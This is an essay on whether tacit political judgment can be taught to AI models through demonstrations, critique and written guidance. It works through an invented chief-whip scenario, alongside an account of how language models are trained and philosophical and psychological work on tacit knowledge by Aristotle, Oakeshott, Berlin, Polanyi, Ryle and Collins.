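# Can practical political judgment be transferred to AI through demonstration and critique?

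## The question and the ways of teaching a model

Political judgment is the ability to see what a particular public situation calls for and what will work in it, when no rule settles the matter. Politicians, party managers, diplomats and their advisers acquire it over years of practice, and many cannot explain how they reach their judgments. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit, meaning that a person shows it in what they do but has not put it into words, or cannot.

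Can such a person pass the ability on to an AI model by showing it examples, correcting its attempts or writing guidance for it? Transfer would mean that what the expert supplied enables the model to judge new cases as well as the expert does, not just repeat the expert's old answers. Much of the evidence comes from fields such as tutoring, customer service and medicine, where researchers have tried this far more often than in politics.

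### A vote on Thursday

In an invented case, a governing party has a majority of six, so it wins by six votes if every member attends and votes with their party. It plans to hold a vote on a pensions bill on Thursday, but four of its members are wavering. The chief whip, who counts and secures the party's votes in parliament, must advise the prime minister whether to hold the vote or postpone it.

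If all four members stay away, the bill passes by two votes. If all four vote against it, it fails by two, and if two vote against it and two stay away, the vote is tied. This arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know which outcome will happen and what it would take to change it. The whip thinks for a few seconds and says to postpone. The whip is usually right, but when asked why, answers that the vote isn't ready, and when pressed, offers reasons that applied just as well to several votes last year that went ahead and passed.

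Real chief whips advise the cabinet on how likely a bill is to pass, according to *Whips*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. Junior whips each look after fifteen to twenty-five MPs, according to Pan Macmillan's *‘You might very well think that’*, so the chief's count depends on several whips' judgments of their MPs. Anne Milton, a former deputy chief whip, recalled in an interview with the Institute for Government (2023) how often she had to tell a minister that a cherished part of a bill would not get through, and ask what compromise was possible. The invented whip's judgment, made in a few seconds, also fits a description of intuition by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Simon, quoted in War Room (2025), an Army War College publication, describes a fast performance by an expert who is "unable to describe in detail the reasoning" behind it.

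### How a language model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of writing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that stops after "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's early guesses are close to random, but after each one the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make plausible words such as "right", "around" or "back" more likely.

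*K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives an unusually full record of the process. The team's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, code, mathematics, science and multilingual writing, and then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully selected material. A body of text that size almost certainly includes political memoirs, debates and newspaper analyses of lost votes, so a model will be able to give some advice about wavering members before the whip supplies any material. Any test of transfer therefore needs the same model without the whip's material as a comparison, to avoid crediting the whip with what the model learned from other sources.

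Pretraining alone yields a base model, which mostly just continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave his name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

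The usual next step is fine-tuning on examples, in which the model repeats the same prediction exercise on a much smaller set of questions with good answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) argues that this mostly draws out and formats abilities that pretraining has already produced. Lambert accepts a similar view of light training but rejects it for heavy training, because base models that practise mathematics problems with feedback go on to score higher on a range of reasoning tests.

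The whip's 400 records of a thousand words each would come to roughly half a million tokens, very little compared with the 330 billion tokens of fine-tuning that *K2-Horizon* reports for the largest model. If *Controllable AI* and Lambert are right about light training, the records could sharpen or redirect a model's existing ability to read wavering members, but could not create that ability.

In training on feedback, the model produces whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The first model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert writes that fine-tuning trains a model towards one specific response, while feedback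 indicates which responses are better and which to avoid.

When a program can check the outcome, for instance by running a piece of software, nobody needs to compare the model's answers. The K2 Team trained copies of its largest model this way in five domains, including search and scientific reasoning, then merged them, and only then fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations, so developers do not always follow the textbook order. No program can check whether postponing a pensions vote was wise. Either the whip has to judge the decision or the developers have to wait for its consequences, which is slow.

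### What the whip could supply

The whip's office has a file of 400 past decisions. For each one, a clerk recorded the bill, the count, which members were doubtful, what they had said, and what the whip decided. These records are demonstrations, and fine-tuning on them trains the model to produce the decision from the situation. This method is attractive mainly because the whip does not have to explain anything. But the file holds only what the clerk wrote down. If the whip changed course after catching a member's expression in a corridor, the file records the decision without the expression that prompted it.

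At least one senior politician has started on something similar. *AI reshaping diplomacy* (Vaswani, 2026), a Bloomberg column also carried by ArcaMax, reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, has an AI tool that gathers speeches and transcripts, many of them his own, into a searchable database. He jokes that he doesn't dare switch it off. The whip's file would be rarer and more useful than a record of what a minister said, because it would show what was decided and on what information.

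Critique starts with the model's own attempt. Suppose the model drafts a memo in favour of holding the vote, because all four members have backed the party on pensions before and one of them, Member B, hasn't complained. The whip writes in the margin that B always complains, so B's silence means B has decided. The whip might never have mentioned this in an interview, without a wrong memo to correct. Developers can then give the model the comment and ask for a second draft, or train the model on the corrected memo.

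Whips already teach each other by correcting mistakes and explaining the reason. The Institute for Government quotes Milton telling a junior whip who had overstepped that "you have got in bad favour with this particular MP", and that the MP would be less inclined to help next time. A whip with little time to train a model could instead pick the better of two memos without giving a reason, which is a preference comparison. This takes seconds, but the model has to infer what was wrong with the other memo.

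Written guidance, in this case, is a ten-page handbook. Some of it would be rules (never go to a vote on a count more than a day old) and some would be advice about what to look for. Developers can train a model on the handbook or supply it along with each question. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says that clear rules are predictable and harder to manipulate, while cultivated judgment can adapt to cases nobody foresaw. It generally favours judgment, and tries to explain the rules it keeps. Anthropic (2026) describes the later training of its autumn models as aiming at the values in that document. A more basic problem with the handbook is that the whip would struggle to fill ten pages.

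In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these channels carry different amounts of information. They used 317 million judgments that people had already made about texts in seven fields, including law, journalism, mathematics and humour, but not parliamentary tactics. They gave learners the same judgments as raw examples, as written criteria and as computer programs. They expected the criteria to carry no more than the examples, and the programs no more than the criteria, because a summary cannot hold more information about the data than the data themselves. That reasoning applies to a handbook that somebody distils from the 400 records, but not to one that the whip writes from memory, which can draw on decades of experience that the records don't contain.

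### Four standards of success

People who report that a model has learned an expert's judgment may mean quite different things. The least demanding standard is that the model matches the expert's past decisions. A lookup table of those decisions would meet this standard, but it would not contain a decision on a new bill.

Matching the expert on new cases is harder. The obvious test is to keep some of the records out of training and see whether the model agrees with the whip on those, but a high score can be misleading. Suppose the whip went ahead in 340 of the 400 cases. A model that always recommended going ahead would agree with the whip about 85% of the time, but it would be useless because the whip's value lies in recognizing the other 15%.

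Giving sound reasons is a separate ability from reaching the right answer, and a model could have either without the other. Perhaps the clerk wrote longer notes whenever the whip was worried. A model could then identify the postponements by the length of the record, do well on every case outside the training set, and fail when a new clerk arrived. A model could also write the prime minister a memo on the pensions bill that discusses the issues well but reaches the wrong conclusion. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026) reports a similar fault in urban planning, a field that at least borders on politics. Language models gave answers that mentioned relevant considerations and cited appropriate literature, but expert panellists found that they lacked "professional sense". The paper also claims that no amount of text could supply what was missing, but that claim comes from its theory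 of practical wisdom, and the benchmark did not measure it.

The whip also fails to give sound reasons, so requiring them of the model asks more of it than of the expert. That may well be fair for a machine that advises a government, but the extra demand should have its own defence.

The last standard is producing good results, which here means passing the bill without doing the party more harm than it can bear. A model that copied the whip perfectly, including the whip's reasons, would produce bad results wherever the whip was wrong. To do better than the whip, a model would sometimes have to disagree. Results are also hard to judge. If the whip postpones the vote, nobody learns whether it would have failed on Thursday. If the government goes ahead and wins by two votes, one of the four may resent the pressure for years. And some people will think that passing the pensions bill is itself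 a bad result.

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, reviewing a book by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith on whether machines can have judgment, argued that Smith defends a highly idealized conception of judgment (Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*). Transfer requires less. The whip is only usually right, so transfer would succeed if the whip's teaching made a model usually right about the same hard cases.

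### The argument against transfer

The main argument that this cannot happen is older than language models. As *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that AI built on symbols and rules would fail, because skilled performance rests on know-how that rules cannot capture. Applied to politics, the argument runs:

1. Political judgment is largely tacit.
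2. What is tacit cannot be fully stated.
3. A machine acquires only what someone has stated.

Therefore a machine cannot acquire political judgment.

The word "largely" leaves room for a machine to learn whatever part of political judgment people can state, so strictly the argument should conclude that a machine cannot acquire most of it. Defenders of the argument could accept that amendment and lose little, because the whip is worth consulting for the part that doesn't fit in a handbook.

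Wood and Rebera (2026) hold these premises in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, which is mainly about the military. They write that humans can appreciate and respond to situations in "uncodifiable" ways, and that if anyone could codify these capacities, somebody would probably have built them into the machines.

Brookings' commentary *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* uses an example closer to government. It draws on 102 randomized trials of job-market programmes, whose results varied enormously. For the vocational training programmes, differences in design and context explained only about 30% of the variation, and the commentary suggests that the tacit skill of the people running them explains some of the rest. It adds that people must extract this skill and put it into words before AI can use it, which is almost exactly premise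 3. The unexplained 70% is weak support for premise 1 because, as the commentary acknowledges, it also includes the effects of measurement error and missing variables.

Practitioners often hold the conclusion on other grounds. AFSA, the American diplomats' professional association, published an article insisting that strategic judgment must remain a human responsibility. In the column that ArcaMax carried, Balakrishnan says that one can delegate work but not accountability. That could be true even of a machine with flawless judgment, so refuting the three premises would not refute it. On the other side, the War Room article urges military researchers to assume that human intuition has no inherent advantage over AI. It offers this assumption as a basis for planning research and does not show that anyone has transferred human intuition to a machine.

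The following sections test each premise. Much depends on the meaning of "stated" in premise 3. The handbook states how to judge. The margin note about Member B states something the whip had been unable to put into words until a memo got it wrong. The 400 records state only what the whip decided, and whether a machine can infer the judgment behind those decisions depends as much on the machine as on the whip.

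## What political judgment is

The argument against transfer starts from the claim that political judgment is largely tacit. Testing that claim requires knowing what political judgment consists of. The philosophers who have described it most closely agree that it deals with particular situations and that rules cannot replace it. They disagree about whether a wicked person can have it and whether it can be taught.

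### Practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC, Aristotle calls this ability practical wisdom and defines it as a true and reasoned capacity to act with regard to human goods. His example is the Athenian statesman Pericles, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. Aristotle says political wisdom is the same state of mind applied to the city.

Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particular facts as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, is less likely to improve anyone's health than someone who just knows that chicken is healthy. In the same way, a new whip could learn from a handbook to worry about members who behave out of character, but that is little use if the whip doesn't know that Member B always complains.

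Such knowledge takes time to acquire. Aristotle observes that young people become good mathematicians but that nobody expects them to have practical wisdom, because only experience makes particulars familiar. He compares recognizing what a situation is to seeing that a figure is a triangle, which we perceive rather than prove. He concludes that people should heed the unproved sayings of the experienced as much as proofs, because experience has taught them to see correctly. This is a good reason to record the whip's verdicts even when the whip can't justify them.

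But he also thinks that good deliberation involves reasoning and usually takes a long time, and that someone who reaches the right conclusion by a faulty argument has not deliberated well. By this standard, the whip who says "postpone" after a few seconds may have perceived something, or may just be good at guessing, but has not shown excellence in deliberation.

Aristotle also separates practical wisdom from cleverness, which is the ability to achieve whatever goal one has chosen. If the goal is bad, cleverness is "mere smartness". Wickedness distorts a person's view of what is worth aiming at, so nobody can be practically wise without being good. A model that could find the surest way to pass any bill, good or bad, would at most be clever. To be practically wise, it would need to have good ends of its own and choose good acts for their own sake.

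On this view, a machine could take a more modest role. Aristotle distinguishes practical wisdom, which issues commands, from what he calls understanding, which covers the same matters but only judges. A model that soundly assessed the whip's plan and left the decision to the prime minister would be doing the work of understanding.

### What the cookery book leaves out

In *Rationalism in Politics*, the British philosopher Michael Oakeshott (1947) distinguishes technical knowledge from practical knowledge. He defines technical knowledge as whatever people can formulate as rules, principles or directions, such as the contents of a cookery book or the Highway Code. Practical knowledge, in his account, exists only in use, and nobody can put it into rules. He holds that every activity involves both, and that this is especially plain in diplomacy, among other arts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of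 Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* (2016) connects practical knowledge with what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called "knowing how", as opposed to "knowing that".

Oakeshott holds that rules alone don't tell us what to do, and that we need practical knowledge both to decide that and to do it well. A doctor needs it to make the diagnosis as well as to have a good bedside manner. Likewise, the whip needs it to see that the vote isn't ready, and then to handle Member B tactfully.

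Practical knowledge, he writes, can "neither be taught nor learned, but only imparted and acquired". The pupil acquires it through continuous contact with someone who is always practising the activity, usually while learning the technique. A chess player picks up style and insight along with the moves, and a scientist comes to sense when a technique is leading the research astray. Pupils often cannot say exactly what they have gained.

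If Oakeshott is right, people regularly pass on practical knowledge without stating it. Premise 2, that nobody can fully state tacit knowledge, would then not prevent transfer between people. The argument against transfer to machines would depend on premise 3, that a machine acquires only what someone has stated.

He adds that nobody can impart anything to an empty mind. Even a person learning the rules of a game is reshaping knowledge they already have. A pretrained language model meets this condition better than a program that starts with only a list of rules. Continuous contact is harder to arrange. Reading the 400 records of the whip's past decisions is not much like being in the office while the whip makes one. A model that drafts memos every day and receives the whip's corrections is closer to an apprentice, although it still doesn't accompany the whip around the legislature.

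The practical knowledge such an apprentice gains is also local. *Conservatism in Britain* (1957), an essay on Oakeshott, explains that practical knowledge in his sense holds for one country and one age, and has no final goal. Falck, in *Romanticism in Politics*, quotes Oakeshott's image of politics as sailing a sea with no "appointed destination", where the aim is to keep afloat. A machine would therefore need deep familiarity with the habits of a particular society, but no theory of the good society. Learning from a whip at Westminster would give a model no basis for judgment in Washington, or at Westminster thirty years later.

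### Bismarck and Joseph II

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin opened a BBC radio talk (Berlin, 1957) by asking what it is to have good judgment in politics. According to The New York Review of Books, the printed text (Berlin, 1996) was reconstructed from notes and a recording of the broadcast.

Berlin argues that successful statesmen are unusually good at integrating data that are "too many, too swift, too intermingled" for anyone to pin down and label. They see the data as parts of one pattern, and in practical terms, as things that they and other people can do something about. Berlin compares the statesman to a driver in desperate haste who reaches a rickety bridge and must decide at once whether it will bear the car. Knowing some engineering would help the driver, but only if it had already become half instinctive. Berlin says that "we do not readily suppose" that anyone can literally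 teach this capacity, which is more cautious than saying that nobody can.

Smith (2024), in *Isaiah Berlin and the Aesthetics of Judgment*, finds Berlin undecided about whether judgment is a skill that people can pass on or a gift, like an ear for music. Smith points out that Berlin also wrote character sketches of leaders such as Churchill, apparently believing that people can learn from examples what they cannot learn from rules.

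Berlin compares Otto von Bismarck, who led the unification of Germany in the nineteenth century, with Joseph II of Austria, an emperor of the century before who had to withdraw many of his reforms. He thinks Joseph very probably had a more distinguished intellect than Bismarck and was far better read. He also thinks Joseph was certainly a morally better man than Frederick the Great or Catherine II of Russia, who achieved far more of what they wanted. But Joseph was inept, while Bismarck, whom Berlin calls far from admirable, understood how Germans, Frenchmen, Italians and Russians would react to what he did. Berlin says successful statesmen have this understanding "whether they are wicked or virtuous".

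Aristotle could not agree, because in his view Bismarck was only clever if his ends were bad. Joseph would not count as wise either, since practical wisdom also requires finding the right means, and he didn't find them. Oakeshott would probably have called Joseph a Rationalist, his term for someone who trusts only technique and would rather replace an institution than repair it.

Smith argues that success is a poor measure of judgment, even though Bismarck's success makes him a convincing example. He imagines a baseball manager with a one-run lead who judges well, studying the statistics and consulting the pitcher and catcher before bringing in a relief pitcher, but loses the game when the reliever gives up a home run. Smith also complains that, without a better definition of success, Berlin's lists of good and bad statesmen read like personal likes and dislikes. The treatment of Napoleon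 supports this complaint, since the 1996 text lists him among the leaders who understood their material, while Smith's summary lists him among the fanatics. Developers who chose whom to learn from by their success would be selecting partly for luck.

Berlin's view requires much less of a machine's character than Aristotle's does. The machine would need close contact with the situation as it changed, the ability to fit the pieces together, and a record of guessing correctly how things would turn out. It would not have to explain itself, since Bismarck, as far as anyone knows, managed without conscious inference. It would not have to be good either, so it would be just as useful to a bad government as to a good one.

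Berlin better describes the knowledge of what will work in a situation, but Aristotle is right that this knowledge does not settle what is worth doing. A model could therefore learn everything Bismarck knew about how other people would react and still need someone else to supply its aims.

### Expertise, intelligence and ideology

Political judgment differs from policy expertise, which is knowledge of a subject. A pensions economist may know what a bill will cost in thirty years but not what a particular legislator will do about it this week. Isaiah Berlin remarks that Auguste Comte, the father of sociology, knew many more facts and laws than any politician, yet his theories are now a fossil. Berlin applied the same point to himself when Hörcher, then a student from behind the Iron Curtain, visited him in Oxford in 1987–88 and asked what people in the Eastern Bloc ought to do. As Hörcher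 recalls in *Isaiah Berlin on prudence, practical judgement and the sense of history* (2026), Berlin replied that he couldn't help at all. The people affected had to find the answer themselves, and his knowledge of political theory and history did not qualify him to find it for them.

Political judgment also differs from general intelligence. Berlin says that Newton, Einstein and Russell conspicuously lacked political understanding, and Aristotle says that the philosophers Thales and Anaxagoras knew things that were remarkable, difficult and useless. A model's high scores in mathematics are therefore weak evidence that it would have known to postpone the pensions vote. The scores are still relevant, because Aristotle also holds that practical wisdom requires cleverness.

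An ideology is a general scheme of what society should be like. Oakeshott calls it an abridgment of a tradition because it keeps the principles but drops the detail people need to apply them. Judgment can serve opposed ideologies. The government's and opposition's chief whips might agree that the government will lose a vote, even though only the opposition wants that result. This complicates training, because records from one party's whip are full of that party's aims, and a model might well learn the aims more easily than the judgment.

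### Five parts that researchers could test

Political judgment has at least five parts, and a model could be good at some of them and bad at others.

| Part | The whip's question | A possible test of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | Would the bill pass on Thursday? | Compare its probabilities with the results of many votes |
| Reading people | Has Member B already decided? | Compare its reading with what B later does |
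| Timing | Would next week be better? | Compare similar bills that went to a vote early and late |
| Moving others | What would win B back? | Measure whether people change their position |
| Choosing between ends | Is the bill worth years of resentment? | Ask judges with different politics to assess its reasons |

Forecasting is only part of political judgment, but it is the easiest part to score, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock has measured it at length in political experts. Berlin comes close to treating it as the whole ability when he says that Bismarck succeeded because he could guess how things would turn out. But a prime minister who knows the bill will probably fail still has to decide what to do about it. A good forecast can also look wrong afterwards because someone acted on it. If the whip predicts a defeat and then prevents it by persuading B, the prediction turns out false.

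Political judgment includes timing and persuasion, which are easy to overlook because they look like matters of execution. Aristotle counts the right time as part of good deliberation, along with the right end and the right manner. Persuasion matters because, in Oakeshott's view as reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no course of action in politics is demonstrably correct, and an argument can only be more or less convincing than its rivals. A whip who sees that the vote isn't ready but can't convince the prime minister of this has only part of what the job requires.

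A choice between ends can't be checked against a correct answer. A model's choice could be consistent, well informed and carefully explained, and reasonable people would still reject it because they care more about pensioners than about party unity, or the reverse.

### How much of it is tacit?

The philosophers use reflection and well-chosen examples to support premise 1, that political judgment is largely tacit. None of them measured how much of it is tacit. Oakeshott says every activity involves both technical and practical knowledge, but not how much of each. Smith reads Aristotle as holding that people can give reasons for their judgments, even though they can't reduce those judgments to rules.

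Much of Berlin's case is about laws. He argues that the supposed laws of politics are either truisms, such as that reaction follows most revolutions, or generalizations that events soon upset. This is persuasive, but knowledge that isn't a law can still be easy to state. The whip's note about Member B's silence, for example, concerns one person and fits in a margin. An experienced whip may know thousands of such things. Nobody has written them down because there are too many and most will never matter, not because they can't be put into words.

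The premise that political judgment is largely tacit is more plausible for some parts of judgment than for others. A forecaster can write down the vote count and each member's voting record. Reading a face or sensing that the mood of a meeting has changed is much more likely to depend on tacit knowledge. Choosing between ends is hard mainly because people disagree, and they can often explain why. Judgments about people and timing may be largely tacit, but the philosophers have not shown that political judgment as a whole is.

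The tacit share of political judgment can also shrink. Berlin says that people should put into words whatever they can, and he rejects the romantic idea that analysis spoils its subject. He allows that a reliable science of politics may be possible in principle, though very far off. Each margin note the whip writes puts one more piece of tacit judgment into words.

Berlin thinks that science cannot grasp the tacit part of political judgment because the particulars are too small, too varied and too quick, and combine in too many ways, for the abstraction that a science needs. A science of the kind he has in mind discards most of the detail to arrive at a law. A language model's weights can instead fit an enormous number of small regularities and their combinations, without anyone having to name them or state a law. A person who integrates countless unlabelled particulars into a pattern, and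 can't say how, seems to be doing something much like what a trained network does.

Berlin would have resisted the comparison. Smith recounts that in another essay Berlin discussed Richard Porson, a classical scholar who discovered a metrical pattern in Greek verse, and doubted that a computer given all the relevant data could have found it. He thought Porson's achievement was hard to generalize, partly because the facts were too minute and too many, and too few people had the knack. The scarcity of such people makes demonstrations hard to collect, but if there are too many facts for most scholars to handle, that is a reason to try a machine.

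Berlin's other reasons are stronger. He says the statesman has "direct, almost sensuous contact" with the data, which a model working from the clerk's file lacks, however skilled it is at integration. He also imagines a statesman who asks specialists to collect similar cases from history. They find few, because human experience is so varied, and those few have too little in common to guide anyone. A model can use more than the common features, but if only five of the whip's 400 cases resemble the pensions vote, it may have no way to tell which of their details mattered. Pretraining would help it understand how people generally behave, but not how Member B in particular does.

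Politics also changes while the model is learning it. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the things that make problems intractable, calling a problem non-stationary when the underlying process shifts over time, so that nobody can learn the probabilities. A general election that replaces half the party's members would make much of the whip's file obsolete, along with much of the whip's own experience, so what matters is whether the model or the whip adapts faster.

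Berlin's description doesn't rule out a statistical learner in principle, provided that it gets information about much more of the situation than a clerk's file contains, has enough comparable cases, and adapts as the people change.

### Machines that know their limits

Johnson and colleagues propose a different way to improve a machine's judgment. They describe wisdom as a set of strategies for handling intractable problems. Some strategies deal with the problem itself, such as a rule of thumb or a story about what causes what. Others are metacognitive, meaning they manage the reasoner's thinking by checking whether the necessary facts are available, choosing between conflicting strategies, and rejecting results that make no sense. In one of their examples, an invented political consultant named Ron imagines that his candidate has lost the election and works out what might have caused the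 loss.

The May 2025 version of the paper argues that AI systems are particularly weak at metacognition and often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance. Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom* reports that the paper has since appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* and that the researchers next intend to work with industry on computational models of human wisdom. They have proposed a research programme but have not yet built a wise machine.

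The word "wise" makes the moral side of the proposal sound more settled than it is. Some of the psychological theories that Johnson and colleagues survey tie wisdom to the common good, as Aristotle did. But Ron uses his wisdom to get a candidate elected, and the example leaves open whether the candidate deserves to win. Aristotle would need to know more about the candidate before calling Ron wise rather than clever.

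If the whip asked such a machine about the pensions vote, it would flag that it lacked information about how Member B usually behaves, and request it before recommending anything. In answering, the whip might put something into words for the first time. Most of these habits could also be written into the ten-page handbook: imagining that the vote has failed and asking why, consulting whoever knows the member best, and being less confident in unfamiliar cases. But a newcomer who followed all of them would still have to ask the whip what B's silence meant.

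## What tacit knowledge is and whether a machine can acquire it

The phrase "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is recognizing a face. Most people can pick a friend out of a crowd of thousands, but they can't describe the friend well enough for a stranger to do the same.

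Polanyi also discussed a partial way to convey knowledge that people can't put into words. Police can show a witness pictures of noses, mouths and other features, then combine the ones the witness picks into a fair likeness. The witness still can't explain how they match a nose to a memory, but their choices convey much of what they know. Similarly, a whip can convey some of their judgment by picking the better of two memos, even if they can't say what is wrong with the other.

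### Why rules need someone who can apply them

Gilbert Ryle separated "knowing how" to do something from "knowing that" something is true. McIntyre, in *The Critique of Scientism*, gives the example of a person who knows how to speak English but cannot formulate its grammar. Ryle asked what makes an action intelligent, and he attacked a doctrine he called intellectualism, which holds that an action is intelligent only because the person first considers a rule and then follows it.

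Suppose the whip's handbook forbids going to a vote on a count more than a day old. On Thursday the count is 26 hours old, but the whip has spent most of those hours in a room with all four doubtful members. The whip has to judge whether the rule still applies. The handbook could add a second rule about exceptions, but judging whether this case falls under it would take a third rule, and so on. Deciding which of the handbook's rules is relevant leads to the same regress. Ryle concluded that if every intelligent act had to begin with intelligently considering a rule, "no intelligent act, practical or theoretical could ever begin". People do act intelligently, so at some point they must apply a rule well without consulting another.

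Ryle's regress argument limits what a handbook alone can do for any reader, human or machine, but it doesn't show that a machine can't have know-how. The regress stops when something responds well without looking up a further rule, and the argument gives no reason why only a person could do that. A trained model computes an answer from its weights without consulting a rule for producing it, though the answer may be bad. People can also still describe know-how afterwards, as grammarians have done for much of English.

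### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010) that the word "tacit" covers three different things.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but haven't. They may be keeping it secret, or they may not realize that anyone lacks it or that it matters. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Scientists might one day describe it completely, but reading the description wouldn't enable a beginner to ride. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it and keep it up to date by living in that community. Collins and Thorne (2026) illustrate this in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* by comparing a salute with a greeting. A salute can be the same movement every time, but a greeting has to change depending on who is present, and the wrong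 one may seem joking, hostile or foreign.

Much of the invented whip's knowledge is relational. The whip knows that Member B always complains, that another member has wanted a committee seat for years, and that a third no longer believes the pensions minister's promises. The whip could write down any of these facts if there were a reason to think of it.

A whip's ability to hear strain in a member's voice on the telephone, or to notice an expression in a corridor, is closer to somatic knowledge. The whip may be unable to say what gave the member away.

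The collective part consists of conventions. In the whip's party, calling a bill "interesting" may be a warning, and missing a vote on pensions may be forgivable when missing one on the budget is not. The whip also knows how much pressure one can put on a colleague before it counts as bullying, and that this limit has changed since the whip was first elected.

A single judgment can draw on more than one kind of tacit knowledge. It is a relational fact that B usually complains, but only someone familiar with the party would know that silence there means a decision rather than good manners.

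### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

Collins began by studying physicists. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, about twice the pressure anyone else had reached. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). He interviewed their members in depth, and later interviewed scientists at the five North American laboratories that had helped bring the technique to Britain.

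Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone. Several had tried, and about thirteen papers citing the original article were appearing each quarter. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged people with one that had a working laser. Collins heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device. Another British group made what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to run, and gave up.

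One of the missing details was the length of a wire. As Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A*, a physicist working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode so long that its inductance (its opposition to a sudden change in current) was too high for the laser to work. A physicist who had visited a successful laboratory would copy its metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode. Collins and Thorne add that this could happen without anyone understanding inductance. The visitor would have learned by imitation something that neither the visitor nor the laboratory's staff could have stated.

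The experts could also be wrong about what mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which another laboratory found impossible. A third laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The whip's rule about day-old counts might also be unnecessary, even if the whip has followed it scrupulously for years.

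The study can't show how much of this knowledge was impossible to put into words, because the physicists were also competing with each other and keeping secrets. One said he had always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains enough to prove that you have done it, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Collins also grants that a new experimental field probably suits his thesis unusually well. I expect political memoirs to have much the same fault as the early laser papers, since a former whip has every reason to report winning a vote and some good reasons not to explain how.

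Once physicists understood the role of inductance, anyone could add the length of the wire to the instructions. Collins and Thorne accept that people can make relational knowledge explicit in this way. But they argue that new tacit knowledge will always appear, because people keep trying things before they understand why those things work.

### Doing it well and explaining it badly

Psychologists have tried to separate skill from explanation in the laboratory. Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, ran three experiments in which people learned to control simple computer simulations. In one simulation the player ran a sugar factory, choosing how many workers to employ and trying to keep output near 9,000 tons. The factory followed an equation that the player didn't see:

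output now = 2 × workers now − previous output

Output is measured in thousands of tons and workers in hundreds, and the program keeps both numbers between 1 and 12. If the factory last produced 5,000 tons and the player employs 800 workers, the factory next produces 11,000 tons (2 × 8 − 5 = 11). If the player keeps 800 workers, output falls back to 5,000 tons (2 × 8 − 11 = 5). The program also raises or lowers the result by 1,000 tons on about two-thirds of turns, which makes the pattern hard to spot.

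Practice made people better at controlling the simulations but no better at answering written questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also talked aloud as they worked. If models resembled people in this respect, a model could pass an exam on the whip's handbook and still give bad advice.

Players who controlled the factory better tended to answer questions about it worse, which psychologists took as a sign that people have a separate, unconscious way of learning. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995) later offered a more ordinary explanation in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*. Good players spend most of their time near the target, so they see fewer of the factory's possible moves, and the questions included many moves they had never seen. When 38 students at the University of Bonn played the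 game, they were on target for about 7.6 of the first 30 turns and 9.1 of the next 30, a rise that could easily have been chance. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, reviewed related studies and found little evidence that players were unable to put their knowledge into words.

The factory is therefore weak evidence that some knowledge can't be put into words, and better evidence that an interviewer can ask the wrong questions. A whip might answer questions about hypothetical bills badly because they have never let a bill get into the situations described.

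People also give false explanations in good faith, which is a worse problem for anyone collecting them. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position had affected their choice.

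In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named several things, including a detergent. The word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but almost never cited them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

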